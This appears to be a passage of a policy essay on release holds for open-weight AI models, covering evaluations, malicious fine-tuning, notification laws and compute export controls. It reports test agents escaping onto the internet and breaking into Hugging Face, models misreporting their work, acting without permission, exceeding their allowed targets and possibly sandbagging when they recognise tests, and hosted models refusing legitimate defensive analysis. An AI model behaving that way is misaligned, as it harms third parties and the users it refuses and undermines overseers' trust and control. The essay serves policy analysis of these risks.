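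Nobody knows the value of μ. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks software flaws found with AI and reports them to the government and to operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gives no figures for how quickly anyone fixes the flaws. Those figures would be more useful for setting the length of a hold than another measurement of the lag.

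The attackers' rate in the example is just as uncertain, because a given actor can need more or less time than the lag between two releases. An attacker who steals the weights or needs only one narrow skill may have a substitute much sooner. Someone without the right hardware may wait longer, even after a comparable model is public. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best AI systems within a year. That may be a better guide to how long an attacker with only a home computer would wait, although it describes general ability, not hacking.

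The time gained also depends on how soon the authority acts. Researchers count the lag from the closed model's release, so an authority that acts three months after release has about half of a six-month lag left.

### Which policy the model favours

Commey then compares four policies: keeping a model under controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. He adds up the benefits and harms of each, including a penalty for publication because nobody can recall the weights.

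In Commey's main example, the defender-first policy does slightly better than publication with safeguards, and controlled access does considerably worse than both. The best head start is 1.72 years, far longer than any hold in the debate so far. But Commey capped the head start at two years and warns against reading the result as a recommendation.

He then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, the defender-first policy in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted publication in 6.8 per cent. These are shares of the combinations he chose to test, so they don't show how likely each policy is to be best in reality.

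The ranking depends a good deal on how wide the ranges are. When Commey narrowed them, controlled access was best only 7.7 per cent of the time. When he widened them, it was best 32.3 per cent of the time, almost as often as publication with safeguards. Assumptions about misuse made an even larger difference. Controlled access was best in 2.5 per cent of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent in the highest. How quickly attackers found substitutes mattered less. Controlled access was best in 25.3 per cent of cases where they were slowest and 12.9 per cent where they were fastest.

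These results suggest that an authority that justifies a restriction only by the months it gains has left out some of the most important considerations, including how many casual attackers the restriction would stop and what lawful users would lose. They don't settle whether emergency listing is a good idea in general.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 shows how access can differ from what a release policy is meant to allow. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to test their hacking skills. The agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigation identified an unreleased research model, IM1, as the main driver.

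Hugging Face's security team then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. According to Commey, the team first tried leading hosted models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* lists Claude Opus and Fable among these models. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive records away from outside companies.

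No restriction on release would have delayed this attack, because the model behind it had never been released. Preventing it would have required controls on how OpenAI tested its models internally. The defenders, by contrast, could open an account with a leading provider at any time, but the models wouldn't do the work they needed. In Commey's terms, they still lacked an adequate substitute, even though official policy gave them access.

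GLM-5.2's weights had become public only the previous month. If the US government had listed the model in June and banned American companies from using it, Hugging Face would have lost the tool it turned to. This supports the argument that restrictions can hurt defenders, but it doesn't show that public release is the only way to help them. Commey suggests that providers could create an emergency mode for identified responders, or that organisations could keep a vetted model that isn't public on their own machines. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a self-hosted model ready for work those safeguards block.

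The case is also weak evidence about how fast attackers or defenders usually move. The attackers were a developer's own test agents, not criminals looking for a substitute. Nobody has published how long the refusals delayed the investigation, or compared GLM-5.2 with a closed model that did not refuse.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic whom the article also quotes, thinks this overstates the benefit to defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. He has a point about speed, since Hugging Face had engineers who could run a large model themselves at short notice, and most hospitals don't have such engineers.

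## Whether a dangerous capability can be recognised before release

A restriction gains the most time if it starts before release, but the authority then has no record of harm to rely on. The DEA usually lists a drug after hospitals and police laboratories have encountered it. Evidence about an unreleased AI model has to come mainly from tests, so the case for restricting it before release depends on how often those tests detect real dangers and how often they wrongly flag harmless models.

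### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests how well a model does tasks that matter for a particular kind of harm. Testers can't have a model build a biological weapon to see whether it works, so they choose steps that attackers usually struggle with and write safer tasks that need the same skills, such as finding the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. They score the model's answers, compare them with those of human experts or other models, and decide whether the result crosses a threshold.

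*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the main methods for testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Automated question sets are the easiest to repeat. One virology test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, written by PhD-level virologists. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and see how much the model helps them. Uplift trials compare people with and without access to a model. In one trial from March 2026, novices using several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only an internet search. This comes close to measuring marginal risk, though answering questions falls far short of succeeding in a laboratory.

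A high score is good evidence that a model can do the task, provided the answers haven't leaked into its training data. A low score is much weaker evidence that it can't, because other testers might get the model to do it with different prompts, better tools or more attempts. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

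The gap between a model's test score and its true capability matters most for open-weight models, because users can change the tools and safeguards that the testers saw. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could make it do with further training, and setting a lower danger threshold than for a hosted model.

They argue that testers who tamper with a model in this way get closer to an upper bound on its abilities. The testers' result is a true upper bound only if nobody who later downloads the model has more skill, more money or a better method than they had.

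The result also depends on which attacker the testers assume. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, while several did not describe an attacker. The company Magic was one exception, specifying a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Without such a description, testers have no principled way to decide whether a model should get five attempts at a task or a hundred.

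### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but not build such a model from scratch.

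The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it separately for biology and hacking. The biology training covered web browsing and specialist questions, including some on laboratory procedures with mistakes inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. The hacking training used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must exploit a deliberate weakness to find a hidden piece of text.

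They compared the results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese developers and o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Testing only the released version of a model can be misleading. On written questions about the stages of a biological attack, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat the researchers' estimate of 20 per cent for human experts, though it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Across OpenAI's four main biology tests, the retrained version beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek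 R1.

The hacking training made little difference to gpt-oss. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching published code on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live network the failures would probably reveal the attacker.

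OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but did not significantly advance the most dangerous capabilities, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The researchers retrained gpt-oss but did not retrain rival open-weight models in the same way, so their comparison may have overstated what gpt-oss added. But they may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and an attacker could try to teach the model the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data.

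METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. One was to check a test of laboratory procedures more thoroughly. An early version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model.

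METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not what score would have stopped the release. An authority that ordered a hold on this basis would have trouble defending it to the developer.

### Dangers that the tests missed

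Testers mostly find the dangers they think to look for. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

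That perfect score also reflects only a sample of the model's behaviour. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Later that month, it shelved the next version of Astra, partly because that version exceeded its authority. A good result for one version evidently can't be assumed to hold for an update.

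This test measured how a model behaves, but testers can also miss skills and ways round safeguards. Fable 5 had weeks of testing with government help, but researchers found a way past its safeguards within days of launch. Vetted security partners examined GLM-5.3 before Z.ai published the weights, but the Firefox attacks came to light only afterwards. Although Z.ai's tests hadn't identified this use, they had given a general warning about the model's hacking skills.

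Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in normal use, or do badly on purpose to hide a skill. thezvi worries about deliberate underperformance in biology, where some scores fell slightly, but has no direct evidence of it. Worst-case fine-tuning may help here because it rewards the model for using its full ability.

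### GPT-2 as a false alarm

The best-known early case of holding back a language model is GPT-2. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it published only a small version with 124 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

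In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full version of GPT-2, two computer-science graduates from Brown University published their own model of the same size, after using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outside researchers had shown that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to write extremist propaganda, but the large volume of machine-written deception that OpenAI had feared did not follow the model's release.

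The warning about GPT-2 can therefore reasonably be counted as a false alarm about that model, though not about the technology, since later models do write convincing phishing messages. The case is also weak evidence about capability tests, because OpenAI relied mainly on its staff's judgement of the model's text and had no published threshold that the model had crossed. The company described its approach partly as an experiment in responsible publication, and used the delay to study misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

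The eventual release at least let people find out whether the fear was justified. If a developer never releases a model, outsiders may never learn whether holding it back prevented any harm.

### A hold after internal tests: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September). The model was better than its predecessor at completing long tasks without help. But in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

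Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often, but OpenAI decided it was not reliable enough to release. OpenAI made this decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it often presents new products, so the timing was commercially awkward.

The case shows that internal tests can lead a developer to hold back a finished model before it harms the public, but not how well an authority could do the same. The public accounts of the decision give no scores or thresholds. The tests concerned unreliable behaviour, whereas an authority considering open weights would also need to know what skills a hostile user could draw out of the model.

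OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI said the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have judged the remaining problem less serious, but outsiders would need the scores for both models to tell whether it had applied the same standard.

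### How many harmless models a test would hold

Even a fairly accurate test can hold up many harmless models if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which ten are dangerous, and a test correctly flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The test would flag nine dangerous models and 99 harmless ones.

The test catches nine dangerous models and misses one. It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless models. An authority that held every flagged model would therefore hold eleven harmless models for each dangerous one it caught. In general, the number of harmless models held per dangerous one caught is:

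(1 − p) × f / (p × s)

Here p is the share of models that are dangerous, f is the share of harmless models that the test flags, and s is the share of dangerous models that it catches. The table keeps s at 90 per cent and varies p and f.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Harmless models held per dangerous one caught, if the test wrongly flags 10% | If it wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 11 |
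| 1% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.1 |

Eleven false alarms might be acceptable if each hold lasted two weeks and the dangerous model could help cause a pandemic, but they would be much harder to justify if each hold lasted a year.

A second test would reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the authority would hold about ten harmless models and catch about eight dangerous ones, missing two instead of one. Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent, since two teams using the same flawed questions would tend to make the same mistakes.

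Nobody knows these rates for AI. An authority could roughly estimate how often testers miss a skill by training some models to have it and then to refuse to use it or hide it, and giving them to testers who don't know which models have it. The share of dangerous models among future releases would be much harder to estimate.

### Computing power, test scores or expert judgement

An authority also has to decide which models to examine. The computing power used in training is the simplest measure, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. But computing power is a poor guide to which skills a model has, so a threshold based on it would include large models with no dangerous skills and miss small ones that had learned a dangerous skill by distillation.

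It can also miss improvements after the main training run, such as the jump in hacking skill from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any important change to a model's data, training, tools or form of release, which would catch more of these cases.

Test scores measure the danger more directly, but they miss skills that nobody tested and skills that the testers failed to draw out. Scores can also be too high if the model looks up the answers, so OpenAI blocked websites containing solutions when it tested gpt-oss on hacking. A developer could also get under a fixed cutoff by training a model to do badly on the known questions while leaving most of the underlying skill in place.

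Experts can consider a threat that no test covers yet, and they can notice when a score makes no sense. But their judgement is harder to predict or challenge, and it may depend heavily on which experts are consulted. They can overestimate a new capability, as they did with GPT-2, and can just as easily overlook one outside their own field.

These triggers would work better in sequence. Computing power could select models for testing, scores could identify the suspicious ones, and experts could decide which of those to hold. In the invented example, suppose a computing threshold selected 100 of the 1,000 models, including eight of the ten dangerous ones. The test would then catch about seven dangerous models and wrongly flag about nine harmless ones, or 1.3 for each dangerous one caught. But the authority would miss almost three dangerous models, including the two that the threshold excluded.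 It would need a way to test models below the threshold when other evidence raised concern.

### What would justify a hold on suspicion

A hold on suspicion starts before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. For open weights, an authority can reasonably accept weaker evidence than it would need for a hosted model, because it can't correct a mistaken release later. It should still need more than a model's size, a striking demonstration or a single way round the safeguards. A convincing test record would have:

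- a specific harm and a specific kind of attacker, with a danger threshold that the authority set before it saw the scores;
- a score at or close to that threshold after testers had removed the safeguards and given the model the training and tools such an attacker could afford;
- a clear advantage over existing open-weight models that had received the same treatment;
- a similar result from a second team with full access to the weights and the freedom to publish its findings without the developer's approval.

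The authority might have to keep some questions and thresholds secret to avoid helping attackers or letting developers train for the test. METR suggests that a developer could at least give its thresholds to outside reviewers before each evaluation. The authority could do the same, which would make it harder to change its thresholds after seeing a result.

Neither GPT-2 nor gpt-oss would have met this standard on the published evidence. OpenAI had published no threshold for GPT-2, and gpt-oss had only a small advantage over other open-weight models. To keep small increases in risk from adding up, the authority would also need to set an absolute level of risk at which it would act, however small the latest increase.

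Scores near the threshold are the hardest to judge. Some of the gpt-oss results had margins of error several points wide, and all of them were lower bounds on capability. A short hold on a model that scores just below the threshold can be justified if a better test, such as one with more attempts or more training, could settle the question in that time. If nobody can name such a test, the authority is unlikely to know more when the hold ends.

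## Notification, deployment holds and compute holds

The DEA has to give thirty days' notice before it restricts a drug. For AI models, the developer has to notify the authority instead, because otherwise officials may first hear of a model when its weights appear on a download site. Officials also need the power to make the developer wait. In late 2026, hardly any law both required notice and gave officials that power.

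### Who has to report a model, and when

The European Union requires the earliest notice. Under Article 52 of its AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model matches the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The company has two weeks from when the model meets that condition, or from when it learns that the model will. Developers book their chips well in advance, so they can know this, and owe the notice, before training ends. The company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of the model.

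Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a company notifies the Commission that a model exists or soon will. The company does not have to give a release date, and it can publish the weights without waiting for an answer. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds a safety report, which signatories send to the Commission around the time they put a model on the market. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards beforehand.

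California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers must publish a report on a new or substantially changed model before or when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Every covered developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

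New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows California's law, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register with a new state office. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, which could have served as a basis for a deployment hold.

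In both states, a company can publish the report when it releases the weights, so officials may get no advance notice. The penalties are also small for these companies, at up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York.

The US federal government has a voluntary arrangement for seeing models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, directed agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore come before even a limited release. They are a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still take part.

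The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking skill. A model dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would not qualify. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. Alarmed officials can ask the developer to wait, but they would need another law to require it. The order leaves such laws intact, and Commerce used one against Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order.

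Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that officials met the order's 1 August deadline for the framework, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short. The most serious gap for emergency listing is that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

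| Rule | What triggers it | When the developer must act | Can the authority make the developer wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Capabilities of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 calculations | Within two weeks, possibly before training ends | Not under this article; Article 93 gives the Commission a separate power to restrict models |
| California, SB 53 | Release of a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations | By the moment of release | No |
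| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | By the moment of release | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Hacking skill above a classified threshold | Voluntary access, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No |

A developer can stay under the computing thresholds by distilling a smaller model, and it can decline the federal review, which is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that bills in Congress, including the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require some evaluation before release.

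### Two holds on hosted models

Without a clear power to order a deployment hold, developers and US officials improvised. Anthropic imposed its own hold on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model for defence, with up to $100 million worth of free use promised by Anthropic.

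According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, and more than 99 per cent of them were still unpatched at the time of the announcement. Finding more flaws would not have helped much until the software makers had patched the ones already found.

The wider public waited nine weeks for a comparable model, until Anthropic released Fable 5 with its classifiers in place on 9 June. An open-weight developer could not end a hold this way, because anyone who downloaded the weights could run them without the classifiers.

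The government had more say over GPT-5.6. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners, and officials approved access "customer by customer", according to a Guardian report cited by SAN (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick personally pressed OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman to get other agencies' agreement before even this limited release. Altman told his staff he did not want to work this way in the long term.

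OpenAI agreed to the arrangement, and the June executive order provides for developers and the government to choose trusted partners together. But OpenAI made its decision within weeks of the order against Anthropic, so it had reason to expect something worse if it refused. A hold that rests on this kind of pressure can begin quickly, but it is hard to challenge because there may be no formal decision for a court to review and no rule for when the hold ends.

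Approving customers one at a time works for a hosted model because OpenAI can close the account of a customer who shares access. Defenders who needed an unreleased open-weight model would have to use it on the developer's servers until the hold ended, since any of them could leak a downloaded copy.

A US law that let officials block the publication of weights might also conflict with the First Amendment. SAN reports that Rozenshtein sees no reason to automatically treat distributing weights as protected speech, and that the courts have not settled the question. A hold would probably be easier to defend if it were short and applied only to the weights, leaving the developer free to describe the model.

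### What to do while a hold lasts

With open weights, the most important work during a hold is work that still protects people after the weights are public. Patching does this, because a repaired hospital system stays protected against that flaw whoever later downloads the model. Biology may have no equivalent that anyone could finish in a few weeks.

A short hold is long enough to improve the safeguards on a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June. Better safeguards help much less on a model with open weights, because users can remove them.

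Filtering the training data is more durable. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text that could help someone make biological weapons. They used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents and a small AI model to check them. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used in training. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data, and tried to teach the filtered models the missing material.

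The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. By the researchers' measure, that was more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after training. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. However, users could still supply the missing information in the prompt.

These results are encouraging for small models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model may be able to work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it has read. An attacker with a large budget could also train for longer than the researchers did. Filtering is likely to be less useful against hacking, because a model that has learned to write and repair software has learned much of what it needs to attack software.

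A 30-day hold is also far too short for a developer to fix a finished model by filtering its training data, because the developer would have to repeat the main training run, which can take months for a leading model. An authority that wants developers to filter their data therefore has to tell them before training starts or soon afterwards. This makes an early notice like the one in Article 52 useful, even though it carries no power to delay a release.

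### Limits on computing power

A compute hold targets the hardware instead of the finished model. An authority could, for example, order cloud companies to pause a customer's training run at a set number of calculations until testers had examined the partly trained model. The authority would need to know who was training which models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 calculations, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A Commerce Department proposal from January 2024 would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks.

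Commerce came at the problem differently in November 2026. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS released a rule against this on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out how it works:

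1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
2. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) passes on an estimate by TechCrunch that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.
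3. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting the chips between buildings.
4. The supplier has to find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them.
5. A data centre that starts serving such companies later needs permission too, even if its chips are already installed.

Data centres that already serve these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also covers some intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a licence may be necessary if a data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but is training models for a Chinese company. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew.

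Like an emergency listing, the rule skipped the usual notice and comment beforehand, because Commerce issued it as an "interim final" rule (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS can also extend the licence requirement by writing to individual companies, as it did with Anthropic in June. But the rule has no expiry date, and it depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on whether a particular model is dangerous. It would not stop a US developer from training such a model at home.

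Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service was not an export, and that Congress has not enacted the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported. A data centre that loses Chinese customers therefore has grounds for a legal challenge.

The same rule abolished an export control on the weights themselves, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. The control would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that it exempted published weights, along with any closed model trained with less compute than the largest published one. Each larger open-weight release would therefore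 have freed more closed models from control. It makes sense to drop a restriction once people have a substitute, but training compute is a crude test of whether one model can replace another.

### Why compute limits reach training but not copying

The computing power of 750 H200 chips, roughly the most that the November rule allows without a licence, illustrates the difference. Each chip can perform about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, the 750 chips perform 3 × 10^17 calculations a second, or about 2.6 × 10^22 a day.

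| Task | What it takes with 750 chips |
|---|---|
| Train a model with 10^25 calculations | About 13 months |
| Train a model with 10^26 calculations | Between ten and eleven years |
| Train Kimi K3 further on one billion tokens | About 35 minutes |
| Run Kimi K3 | 12 to 16 chips per copy, so about 47 to 62 copies at once |
| Copy Kimi K3's weights | None of the chips |

The third row uses the standard approximation that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so training on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 calculations. Real systems would be slower, but even if this estimate were ten times too low, the work would take less than a day.

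A limit on this scale can seriously slow a company that wants to train a leading model from scratch, because the company would need thousands of chips for months and would have trouble hiding them. The limit does little to stop someone from removing a published model's safeguards, and nothing to stop them from sharing the file. An authority could set a limit low enough to catch people running K3, but it would then have to supervise every customer who rents two servers.

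Training also takes less computing over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that continued for two years, a model that now takes 10^25 calculations to train would take an eighth as many, and the 750 chips could train it in about seven weeks instead of 13 months. An authority would have to keep lowering the limit to restrict the same capability, and each reduction would restrict more harmless work.

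A company can also get round a limit more quickly by distilling an existing model, renting from several providers that don't know about each other, using a front company or buying chips from a country outside the controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Customer checks make evasion harder, but they depend on data centre operators telling the truth about customers who pay them a lot of money.

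### An invented case, from notice to expiry

Suppose a country has a law designed for emergency listing. Developers must notify an authority when a training run will exceed 10^25 calculations, and again six weeks before they publish the model's weights. The authority may then put a 30-day hold on publication and extend the hold once, for another 30 days, if it publishes its reasons. After that the hold lapses. An invented company, Alder, is building an open-weight model.

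| Date (2027) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 January | Alder reports the training run. The authority asks how it will filter hazardous biology out of the data. |
| 3 May | Training ends. Alder gives notice that it will publish the weights on 14 June and lets two teams of testers work with them on its premises. |
| 28 May | One team strips the safeguards and finds that the model can break into a common type of industrial controller. Existing open-weight models, after the same treatment, can't. |
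| 7 June | The second team gets a similar result. |
| 9 June | The authority orders a 30-day hold. Alder may not publish the weights or offer the model to the public. |
| 11 June | The controller's manufacturers and some large utilities start using the model on Alder's servers to find and repair flaws. |
| 9 July | Repairs exist for most of the flaws, but many utilities haven't installed them. The authority extends the hold and publishes its reasons. |
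| 8 August | The hold ends. |
| 9 August | Alder publishes the weights, eight weeks later than planned. |

The authority ordered the hold only five days before publication, even though it had six weeks' notice and a clear test result. If the second team had needed another week, the authority would have had to act on one result or allow the weights to be published. An authority in this position could order a short hold based on the first result and lift it if the second team disagreed.

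Defenders had the model for 59 days before anyone could download it. With the illustrative rates from Commey's formula, that gives them about a 28 per cent chance of finishing the repairs before attackers have the capability, or about 48 per cent if they work twice as fast. The utilities that installed the repairs are protected even if the others don't finish in time.

Because Alder's release is final, the authority has to decide before 8 August whether to seek a permanent restriction, and it needs a procedure that can produce one within 60 days. The DEA has at least two years for the same task.

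Alder could also have broken the law and published on 10 June. No later order could have recalled the weights, so the hold works only if the penalty is large enough to deter a company that expects to gain from releasing early. A $1 million fine would be too small. Under the laws in force in late 2026, an American company in Alder's position would have had to publish a report on the day of release and would probably have heard nothing more from regulators.

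### Objections to holds

Much of the harm from delay falls on lawful users. The founder of a music company told Dawn that losing Fable 5 made him see open models as an alternative. On OpenRouter, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June 2026. Most of that period came before the June restrictions, and open models also attracted users with their price, so the figures don't show how many people the restrictions drove away. A hold on an unreleased model is less disruptive than the sudden withdrawal of one that businesses already use. But if tests raise as many false alarms as the last section's example assumed, an authority would impose about eleven unnecessary holds for each useful one, which is a good reason to limit holds to weeks.

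Holds also create more opportunities for leaks, because testers and selected defenders see the model before anyone else. The Congressional Research Service adds that a government collecting sensitive details about models would become a target for hackers. Alder's testers worked on its premises for this reason. If the developer was going to publish the weights anyway, defenders lose the remaining days of the hold when the model leaks. A leak of a model that was meant to stay hosted makes it permanently open-weight, so governments should be particularly reluctant to take copies of such models.

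Companies may try to use holds against their rivals. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting firms use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Officials can also favour some companies over others, especially if they approve customers one by one and test models against a classified threshold. Publishing every hold, with the reasons and the name of whoever asked for it, would make such abuses easier to detect. An outside reviewer with access to the classified threshold could check that officials applied it equally to large and small developers.

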